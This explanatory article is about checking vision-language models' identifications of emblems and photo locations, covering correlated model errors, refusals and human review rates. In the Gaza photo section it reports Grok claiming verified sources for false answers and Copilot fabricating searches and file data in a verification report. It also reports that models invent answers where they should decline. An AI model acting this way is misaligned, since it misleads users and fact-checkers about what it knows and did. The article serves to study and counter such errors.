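The runs have to be independent draws. At the lowest randomness setting, a model will give nearly the same answer every time, whether or not it is right. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) tested text-only models and found that right answers tended to occur together across questions, as did wrong ones, when all the questions in one pass shared a random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt. Ali found no such pattern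 with independent draws, so each run should use a new seed.

### Asking other models

Models from different companies are often trained on much the same pictures and text, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation of an answer. If those data contain thousands of images of a famous club's crest and none of a village club's, the famous club will be each model's most likely answer when shown the village crest, and the models can all make the same mistake.

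*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options, random wrong answers would match a third of the time. Two of Meta's Llama models matched 97% of the time, probably because one was a vision-language model built on a close relative of the other. Models with the same developer, the same underlying architecture or a similar size agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often, so choosing the two best models available does not avoid shared errors.

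In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models probably also lowered the vote's accuracy, so shared errors don't explain the whole gap.

These were text questions with a short list of options. Ali found that part of the pattern in models' answers comes from a preference for certain answer letters, though this result depended largely on one small model. Two VLMs that have to name an emblem without a list are very unlikely to pick the same wrong club by chance. Agreement may therefore be better evidence on open questions, but both models can still mistake an emblem for the same famous lookalike. The British fact-checker Full Fact found that two Gemini models, Grok and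 ChatGPT all called the same AI-generated picture of Earth real.

Agreement between two models is a less reliable sign that an answer is right when the models make the same errors. In a hypothetical test of 100 crests, two models each name 70 correctly. Both are right on 60, only one is right on 20, and both are wrong on 20. If they never gave the same wrong name, every answer they agreed on would be right. If they gave the same wrong name for 17 of the 20 they both got wrong, close to the rate in the Colombian study, they would agree on 77 crests and be right about 60 of them, or 78%, which is only 8 percentage points better than either model alone.

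*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures this as the share of cases in which two models give the same wrong answer, out of all cases in which at least one of them is wrong. In the example, that is 17 out of 40, or 43%. The study samples each model five times per question and compares every run of one model with every run of the other, giving 25 comparisons per question.

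The prompt can also create false agreement among models, because they tend to repeat a user's hint when they can't tell where a photograph was taken. If the analyst gives three models the same wrong caption, all three may repeat it, so each model should get the photograph without the caption.

Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. For 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, even where the majority was wrong. An analyst could send every answer the models disagree on to a reviewer, without treating agreement as a reason to skip review.

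### Low familiarity

Page views and the other proxies for familiarity are useful because they don't depend on the model's own output. They also predict errors fairly well. In *Salient Knowledge Pathways*, accuracy fell steadily as page views fell. For places, Wasi and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of photographs from each country in their test set. That number is only a rough guide to what the models had seen in training, and a model that often guesses "United States" will do well on American photographs without recognising them.

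Sorting answers by how familiar the subject is can miss errors, because the analyst does not yet know the true subject and can look up only the name the model gave. If a model mistakes a village crest for that of a famous club, the analyst will find high page views for the club, and the answer will look safe.

The choice of which answers to review is better based on what the analyst knows before asking the model. A folder of photographs from a rural district will contain mostly obscure emblems, so a world-famous name is a reason to check the answer. The type of scene also helps, because *From Pixels to Places* found that nearly all the models were less accurate on rural, natural and indoor scenes than on urban and outdoor ones. The study took its scene labels from the models, and this worked badly for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which reported a distinctive landmark in 99.67% of the images, compared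 with 41.77% for the other models. A person can usually tell at a glance whether a scene is rural or indoor.

### When a model declines to answer

Models seldom decline the questions they are likely to get wrong, as one would expect when most tests reward guessing. Their refusals therefore do little to show which answers a person must review. Before any fuzzing in the study by Zhou, Song and colleagues, GPT-5 failed on 68.5% of the questions a model should refuse, while the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 failed on 82.0% and 85.5%.

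Zhou, Song and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful makes them invent answers instead of admitting ignorance. Their results for the open InternVL3.5 models don't support this for refusals. Those models failed on 99.5% or 100% of the questions at every stage, including the one before the later training, so that training could hardly have made them worse.

Another way to test abstention is to offer the model four wrong club names and "none of these". Some models prefer certain letters, so the tester should rotate the options and count an item as passed only if the model chooses "none of these" in every order. A model that passes may still guess a club's name when it isn't given a list.

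In Bellingcat's 52-photograph test, Postma and Ramalho counted very few refusals. GeoSeer refused four photographs as unsuitable for geolocation, and Mistral's model refused one because the image contained too little information. Kimi failed to give coordinates for one photograph. Gemini 4 Argon repeatedly timed out on another, but a timeout is a technical failure and shouldn't count as abstention. No model came close to finding the exact spot every time, so refusals can have prevented only a small share of the errors.

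The prompt demanded one set of coordinates, which left little room for any other response. In its June 2025 test, Bellingcat asked only where the photo had been taken. According to dcod.ch's *Les LLMs surpassent-ils Google Lens en géolocalisation visuelle ?* (2025), Claude Sonnet often declined to answer in its extended thinking mode, and other Claude models sometimes named only a continent. The models and photographs also differed, so the wording of the prompts can't fully explain the difference in responses.

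### Stopping at the country

A model can also abstain in part, by naming the country and leaving out the city. The gain in accuracy is large:

| Test and model | City correct | Country correct | Continent correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Pixels to Places*, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.1% | 92.4% | – |
| *From Pixels to Places*, o3 | 42.0% | 88.7% | – |
| *TimeSpot*, Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | 77.3% | 90.5% |
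| *TimeSpot*, GPT-5.2 | – | 62.0% | 81.9% |

On 1,000 street photographs like those in the first row, Gemini 2.5 Pro would fail to name the right city about 559 times and fail to name the right country about 76 times. *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (2025) found a bigger gap for OpenAI's o1, which got 14.2% of cities and 84.5% of countries right.

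The city scores may be too low. Gemini 2.5 Pro's median error was only 4.2 km, so some of its wrong cities were probably suburbs or neighbouring towns. In the tests, models also gave the country as part of a fuller answer, and they might do slightly better or worse if asked for the country alone.

A person should still check the country a model names when a photograph contains no text or landmark. In *TimeSpot*, GPT-5.2 got more than a third of the countries wrong. Models often chose a neighbouring country, such as India for Bangladesh. Geography and geology graduates got 67.9% of the countries right, so the pictures were hard for people too.

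A workable rule is to accept the model's answer for the country without review when it has done well on similar pictures, and to have a person check any city or street it names. This suits work that needs only the country, but it doesn't help an investigator looking for a particular building.

### Letting the consequences set the rule

Whether the 36 remaining errors are tolerable depends on how the descriptions are used. In a private photo library, a wrong search tag may waste a few minutes, and anyone who opens the picture can correct it. But 36 false identifications would be far too many in captions published without review.

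*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of weighing errors against refusals to a 1970 paper by Chow. Applied to human review, a simple version of the rule is to check an answer when

probability that it is wrong × cost of the error > cost of the review

Suppose a review takes five minutes. If a wrong search tag takes ten minutes to fix, review is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above 50%, so even the doubtful group, at 28.5%, could go unchecked. If a false caption leads to 50 hours of corrections and complaints, the threshold falls to about 0.17%, and the confident group, at 6%, needs checking too. For some errors, such as a wrong location on a list of military targets, no such calculation makes sense, and a person has to check every answer.

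Even when the average risk is 6%, some kinds of answers may also have a much higher risk. The 600 confident descriptions might consist of 560 that name well-known landmarks, with 8 errors, and 40 that name unfamiliar emblems, with 28 errors. The emblem descriptions would then be wrong 70% of the time. Sending those 40 to the reviewer as well would raise the workload from 400 to 440 descriptions and leave 8 errors instead of 36.

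A person should review some kinds of answer regardless of the model's confidence. For a moderator, these might include any description that names a hate symbol, and any description of a flag or banner that reports no extremist meaning if the account has posted hate symbols before. For a journalist, they would include every name or place that will appear in print. The analyst can write this list before seeing any results, and it stays valid when the model changes.

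The error rate among the unreviewed answers can change whenever the developer updates the model or new kinds of photographs arrive. A reviewer can detect such changes by checking a random sample of the confident answers. If the reviewer checks 100 of the 600 and finds 6 errors, the 95% Wilson interval for the error rate runs from 2.8% to 12.5%. That is too wide to confirm that the rate is within a 7% limit, but a sample of this size would quickly reveal a rise to 30%.

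## How to carry out human review, and how much it helps

In August 2025, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, where a photograph of a starving girl came from. Grok wrongly answered that it showed a seven-year-old in Yemen in October 2018. Omar al-Qattaa, a photographer for the news agency AFP, had taken it in Gaza City on 2 August 2025. *Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025) reports that Grok's answer spread widely and that people accused a French politician of peddling disinformation for posting the photograph.

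When users objected, Grok replied that it based its answers on verified sources. It later corrected its answer, but the next day it placed the photograph in Yemen again. AFP then tried Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral. Le Chat also answered Yemen, even though Mistral trains it partly on AFP's articles.

Grok made similar mistakes with other press photographs from Gaza that summer. It said an earlier picture by al-Qattaa was from Yemen in 2016, and internet users accused the newspaper Libération, which had published it, of manipulation. *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot* (Atkinson, 2025) describes the same error with an Associated Press photograph. Grok also said a picture of a girl begging for food was taken in Iraq in 2014. According to the German broadcaster DW, an account with nearly two million followers had posted that picture,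 and a user had asked Grok to verify it.

Fact-checkers corrected these errors with ordinary methods. Lusa (2025), the Portuguese news agency, notes that a reverse image search leads to AFP's 23 July report from a refugee camp in Gaza, which includes the Libération picture. EBU's *The Gaza hunger crisis* reports that the Spanish public broadcaster traced the picture of the girl to a food distribution point in Gaza City.

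CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) describes a larger test that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran at about the same time. The researchers gave seven chatbots ten news photographs and asked whether each was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it. Only 14 of the 280 queries (5%) produced the right place, date and photographer. GPT-5 did best, with just over a quarter of its answers fully right.

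Under that strict standard, an answer with the right city but the wrong photographer failed. The chatbots did best on places and worst on photographers, with dates in between, so the 5% is a poor measure of geolocation alone. But news sites had published all ten pictures, and a fact-checker could have found the details fairly quickly with a reverse image search.

One picture showed flooded streets in Valencia, Spain. Grok identified the European licence plate and the architecture, but it relied too much on a shirt that read "Venice Beach" and answered Venice, Italy. For a photograph of the Myanmar earthquake, Microsoft's Copilot produced a verification report with invented searches and file data, which credited the photograph to John Smith and placed it at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. Every chatbot labelled at least one of the real photographs AI-generated.

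Developers have replaced most of these models since 2025. Newer ones would probably score higher, but they still make mistakes of this kind. In August 2026, Full Fact reported that several models had given it misinformation about subjects including AI-generated images, both before and after it published corrections. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a model will give the right answer once a fact-checker has published it.

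### What a reviewer adds

A reviewer who only looks at the picture may add very little. In *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, eight volunteers with little or no GeoGuessr experience, including the researchers, guessed where Street View images came from. Their median error was 3,624 km in the paper's chart and 3,737 km in its table, both about 20 times the 183 km for OpenAI's o1, the best model in the study.

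The volunteers' errors correlated only weakly with GPT-4o's (0.196), so people and the model often failed on different pictures. That would be useful if the reviewer could tell which of two guesses to trust, but someone whose own guesses are usually thousands of kilometres off probably can't.

The best GeoGuessr players do far better than these volunteers, but a reviewer can also check where a photograph came from without recognising the place it shows. AFP knew who had taken the photograph of the girl in Gaza, and spoke to her mother. In another case, AFP (2025) traced a fake photograph with more than a million views to a web developer in the Philippines, who said he had made it "for fun" with Google's image generator.

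Giving the model the same search tools doesn't ensure the same result. In the geolocation study, GPT-4o received the top ten Google Lens results for each image and guessed again, and its country accuracy fell from 80% to under 4%. A drop that large may come from a fault in the set-up, and random Street View frames rarely have a published match. Still, someone has to judge whether a search result shows the same place or just a similar one.

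The model's answer can still save the reviewer time. In the Tow Center test, most of the chatbots read blurred signs in a photograph of a Los Angeles protest, which helped them find the exact spot. Mike Caulfield, who researches online information, told CJR that the value is in getting "a place or a clue you can go verify".

### Reviewing the green shield

Before reading the model's answer, the reviewer looks at the photograph and writes down what they see and what they think it is, for example "green shield, white bird with folded wings, three legible letters, owner unknown". This takes a minute or two and keeps the model's answer from influencing their own reading of the sign. The note also makes it possible to count how often the model's answer changes the reviewer's mind and to check whether each change was right.

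Next, the reviewer looks for the owner in a source that doesn't depend on the model. They search a register of clubs by colour and animal rather than by the name the model gave. A page that repeats a chatbot's answer isn't independent. After Grok placed the begging girl in Iraq, many users posted the same claim, so a search of X would have appeared to confirm it.

To identify the street, the reviewer compares fixed features such as the roofline, the junction and the hill with satellite and street-level images. An older archive picture can help if someone has since repainted or rebuilt the street. If the images leave doubt, someone at a local newspaper or the club's office may recognise the building. "Do you recognise this building?" is a better question than "Is this your clubhouse?", because the second encourages people to say yes. In a war zone, answering even a simple question can endanger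 someone, so the reviewer may have to work without local help.

Suppose the register shows a village club with a green shield, a white bird and a name that fits the three letters. The reviewer now tries to show that this answer is wrong. The obvious alternative is the famous club, so the reviewer checks how its crest would differ from the one in the photograph. The famous club's bird has spread wings and the photographed bird has folded wings, which rules out the famous club unless it once used an older design. Even if the crest is the village club's, the building may belong to someone else.

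Another quick test, for video, is to compare the AI's descriptions of different frames. Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* discusses a clip from Arma 3, a military video game, that people had shared as real footage. Google's AI summary described one frame as a defence system intercepting projectiles and another, taken moments apart, as a SpaceX rocket launching. A reviewer who had tried both frames would have known that at least one description was wrong.

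The record should state the conclusion, how sure the reviewer is, and why. For example, a reviewer might write, "The crest is very likely that of the village club. It matches the register's drawing in colour and wing position, and the three legible letters fit the name. The building may be the clubhouse, but nobody has confirmed this." A colleague who reads this later can see which part to recheck if a new picture turns up.

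If misidentifying a symbol or place could hurt someone, a second person should repeat the work. They should get the photograph and the list of sources but not the first reviewer's conclusion, since a colleague's answer could sway them as easily as a model's. A moderator might require this before removing an account for a hate symbol, and a newsroom might require it before publishing the location of an attack.

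### Published standards

These steps mostly follow rules that investigators and intelligence analysts already use. The Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations, from the UN Human Rights Office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, sets standards for online material that may be used in court. It divides verification into analysis of the source, the file and the content, and its standards include preserving the material and documenting the investigators' work. A VLM's answer belongs in that record, along with the prompt, model version and tool log, because someone may later ask where a lead came from.

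Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires US intelligence analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions and judgments, explain their uncertainty, and consider alternatives. It defines "likely" as 55% to 80% and "very likely" as 80% to 95%. It also distinguishes the probability of a conclusion from confidence in the evidence behind it. For example, a reviewer might judge that the crest is "very likely" the village club's based on a single drawing in a register, and should tell the reader both the probability and the evidence it rests on.

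According to *Holding the Line*, authentication confirms that an item is what someone claims it is, such as a genuine photograph, but doesn't establish that the information in it is true. This distinction matters particularly for photographs. The picture of the girl in Gaza was genuine, but Grok's account of it was false. A picture that people linked to a 2025 train attack in Huntingdon, England, was AI-generated, and Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* reports that Google's AI summary called it a still from a BBC news report. A reviewer needs to check whether each picture is genuine and whether the information about it is true, and the steps above help mainly with the second check.

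The protocol dates from 2020 and the directive from 2015, before chatbots could describe images. Neither gives a rule for how much weight to put on a model's answer. The safest approach is to treat the answer as an anonymous tip, which can start a search but can't support a conclusion.

### How many errors remain

Real reviewers miss some errors and introduce others. Let *e* be the share of the model's answers that are wrong. The catch rate *c* is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer corrects or withdraws, and the spoil rate *s* is the share of right answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. After review, the share of wrong answers is

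*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*

Of the 1,000 descriptions in the earlier example, 150 are wrong. The doubtful group contains 114 of these wrong answers and 286 right ones. This example assumes that a reviewer catches 80% of errors and makes 2% of right answers wrong; both rates are invented.

| Reviewed | Errors missed | Right answers spoiled | Errors nobody looked at | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
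| None | – | – | 150 | 150 |
| The doubtful 400 | 23 | 6 | 36 | 65 |
| All 1,000 | 30 | 17 | 0 | 47 |

Reviewing the 400 doubtful descriptions removes about 85 errors, or one for every five descriptions reviewed. Reviewing the other 600 takes 50% more work but removes only about 18 more errors, or one for every 34.

Review reduces errors only if it corrects more answers than it spoils:

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*s*

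which is the same as

*e* > *s*/(*c* + *s*)

With these rates, the limit is 0.02/0.82, or about 2.4%. If the model is wrong less often than that, this reviewer makes the descriptions worse.

The limit applies to each group of answers separately. In one version of the example, the 600 confident descriptions consist of 560 landmarks with 8 errors and 40 unfamiliar emblems with 28 errors. The landmarks' error rate is 1.4%, which is below the limit, and reviewing them would raise their errors from 8 to about 13. Reviewing the emblems would cut their errors from 28 to about 6. If the reviewer checks only the doubtful 400 and the 40 emblems, about 42 errors remain, compared with 47 after reviewing all 1,000 descriptions.

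### Are these rates realistic?

The most general evidence is discouraging. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size.

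| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI against whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in human review. The results varied widely between experiments, so the averages predict any single case poorly.

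In one of those experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, and people who saw the AI's prediction were right 69% of the time. When classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

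These figures allow a rough check on the invented rates. If people spoiled 2% of the AI's right answers about the birds, they must have corrected about 68% of its errors to reach 90% accuracy, which is fairly close to the 80% in the example. For the hotel reviews, people must have spoiled more answers than they corrected. If they corrected 20% of the AI's errors, they spoiled about 13% of its right answers. An untrained reviewer who overrules a model's guess about a street is probably closer to the hotel case.

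The meta-analysis covers experiments up to mid-2023, so it can include hardly any work on today's VLMs. Most of its tasks were also decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed list of answers. On open-ended tasks, humans and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.19), but the difference was not statistically significant. Naming a crest is open-ended, but it has one right answer, so it is probably closer to a decision task. In the hotel and bird tasks, participants saw only the case, the AI's prediction and sometimes a note on its accuracy. A reviewer with a register of clubs has evidence that the model lacked, which is a good reason to expect proper verification to work better than a second look.

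Showing people the AI's explanation or confidence made no significant difference on average. An analyst can therefore use the model's confidence to choose what to review without showing it to the reviewer. Only three experiments gave people and the AI separate parts of a task, and their average result was positive but too uncertain to rely on. An analyst dividing the work on a photograph this way might have the model transcribe the clear lettering and a person identify the emblem.

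*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) replies to this meta-analysis that experiments often do too little to help participants learn, which keeps them from adapting how they work with an AI. If so, reviewers who see which of their past decisions were right may do better than those participants did. This is plausible and easy to try, since the records of earlier reviews already contain the necessary information.

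#### Automation bias

Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, attributes it to people overlooking signs of an error or thinking the machine's judgment is better than their own.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding looks, and showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main set of 40 mammograms, 12 of the suggested ratings were wrong. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time, and the most experienced about 82%. When it was wrong, these figures fell to about 20% and 46%.

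If we treat these as catch and spoil rates, the most experienced group caught 46% of the errors and spoiled 18% of the right suggestions. Their review would then reduce errors only if the AI were wrong more than 28% of the time, which is 0.18/(0.46 + 0.18). For the least experienced group, that limit is about 50%. This calculation is too harsh on the study, because neighbouring BI-RADS ratings are partly a matter of judgment and a one-step difference counted as an error. Even so, a catch rate of 80% looks optimistic for a reviewer who reads the model's answer first and has only the picture to check it against.

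#### People who can't check by eye

There is little direct research on people checking a VLM's description of a symbol or a place. The nearest evidence concerns blind and low-vision people, who use these models to identify packaged food, medicine and household goods. In a survey of 86 of them by Garg, Tang and colleagues (*It's trained by non-disabled people*, 2026), about three-quarters used AI tools for this at least once a week.

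The researchers also tested four VLMs on 1,859 product photographs that blind and low-vision people had taken. The best model was right on 98% of the pictures without quality problems and on 75% of those with problems such as blur, rotation or a badly framed product. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell to 69% on pictures with several problems at once. Sighted people could recognise the products in many pictures that the models got wrong.

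Garg and colleagues cite an earlier study in which blind participants using a prototype object recogniser on ordinary groceries noticed only half of its mistakes, even after several attempts, possibly because many packages have the same shape and size. The recogniser wasn't a modern VLM, and checking by touch differs from checking by sight. But an analyst checking the name of an unfamiliar crest is in a similarly poor position to notice a mistake.

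With a catch rate of 50% and a spoil rate of 2%, the limit rises to 3.8%. That calculation is often irrelevant for blind users, because many of them choose AI over a human helper to protect their privacy. More than half of the respondents said they would use only AI tools when privacy mattered most. A better photograph or a model that reports blur may help them more than a reviewer would.

### What changes as models improve

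Suppose the reviewer's rates stay at 80% and 2% and the model gets better. If the reviewer checks every answer, the number of errors per 1,000 changes as follows:

| Model's error rate | Errors before review | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 150 | 47 |
| 6% | 60 | 31 |
| 2.4% | 24 | 24 |
| 1% | 10 | 22 |

Even if the model made no errors, this reviewer would introduce 20 errors. The catch rate may also fall, because someone who finds one mistake in every hundred descriptions will be tempted to look less carefully. If the catch rate fell to 40%, the limit would rise to 4.8%.

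Unfamiliar emblems and exact locations are still worth reviewing. Even the best models' error rates for naming the subjects in WorldVQA and for placing photographs within a kilometre are far above any plausible limit for a reviewer with good sources. The limit matters for familiar scenes and broad answers, such as which country a city street is in, where some models are already right more than 90% of the time on similar pictures and may soon pass 98%.

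At low error rates, reducing the spoil rate helps much more than raising the catch rate. A reviewer who catches 95% of errors but still spoils 2% of right answers has a limit of 2.1%, hardly better than before, while one who catches 80% and spoils 0.5% has a limit of 0.6%. The simplest way to reduce the spoil rate is to let reviewers replace a name only if an independent source supports the new one. If they doubt the model's answer but have no such source, they mark it as unconfirmed.

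This rule also makes a second reviewer more useful. Suppose two people check all 1,000 descriptions, each doubts 80% of the 150 wrong names and 2% of the 850 right ones, and a name is held back if either person doubts it. If their mistakes are independent, only 6 wrong names get through, and about 34 right ones are held back. In reality their mistakes will overlap, especially if both know the famous club and neither knows the village one, so more than 6 wrong names would get through.

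An organisation can measure its reviewers' catch and spoil rates by mixing descriptions with known answers into their normal work, without marking them as tests. Suppose a reviewer corrects 40 of 50 planted errors and spoils 2 of 100 right answers. The measured rates are 80% and 2%, but the 95% Wilson interval for the spoil rate is about 0.6% to 7%. With an 80% catch rate, the limit could then be anywhere from roughly 0.7% to 8%. Narrowing that range takes several hundred right answers, which a busy team can collect over a few months.
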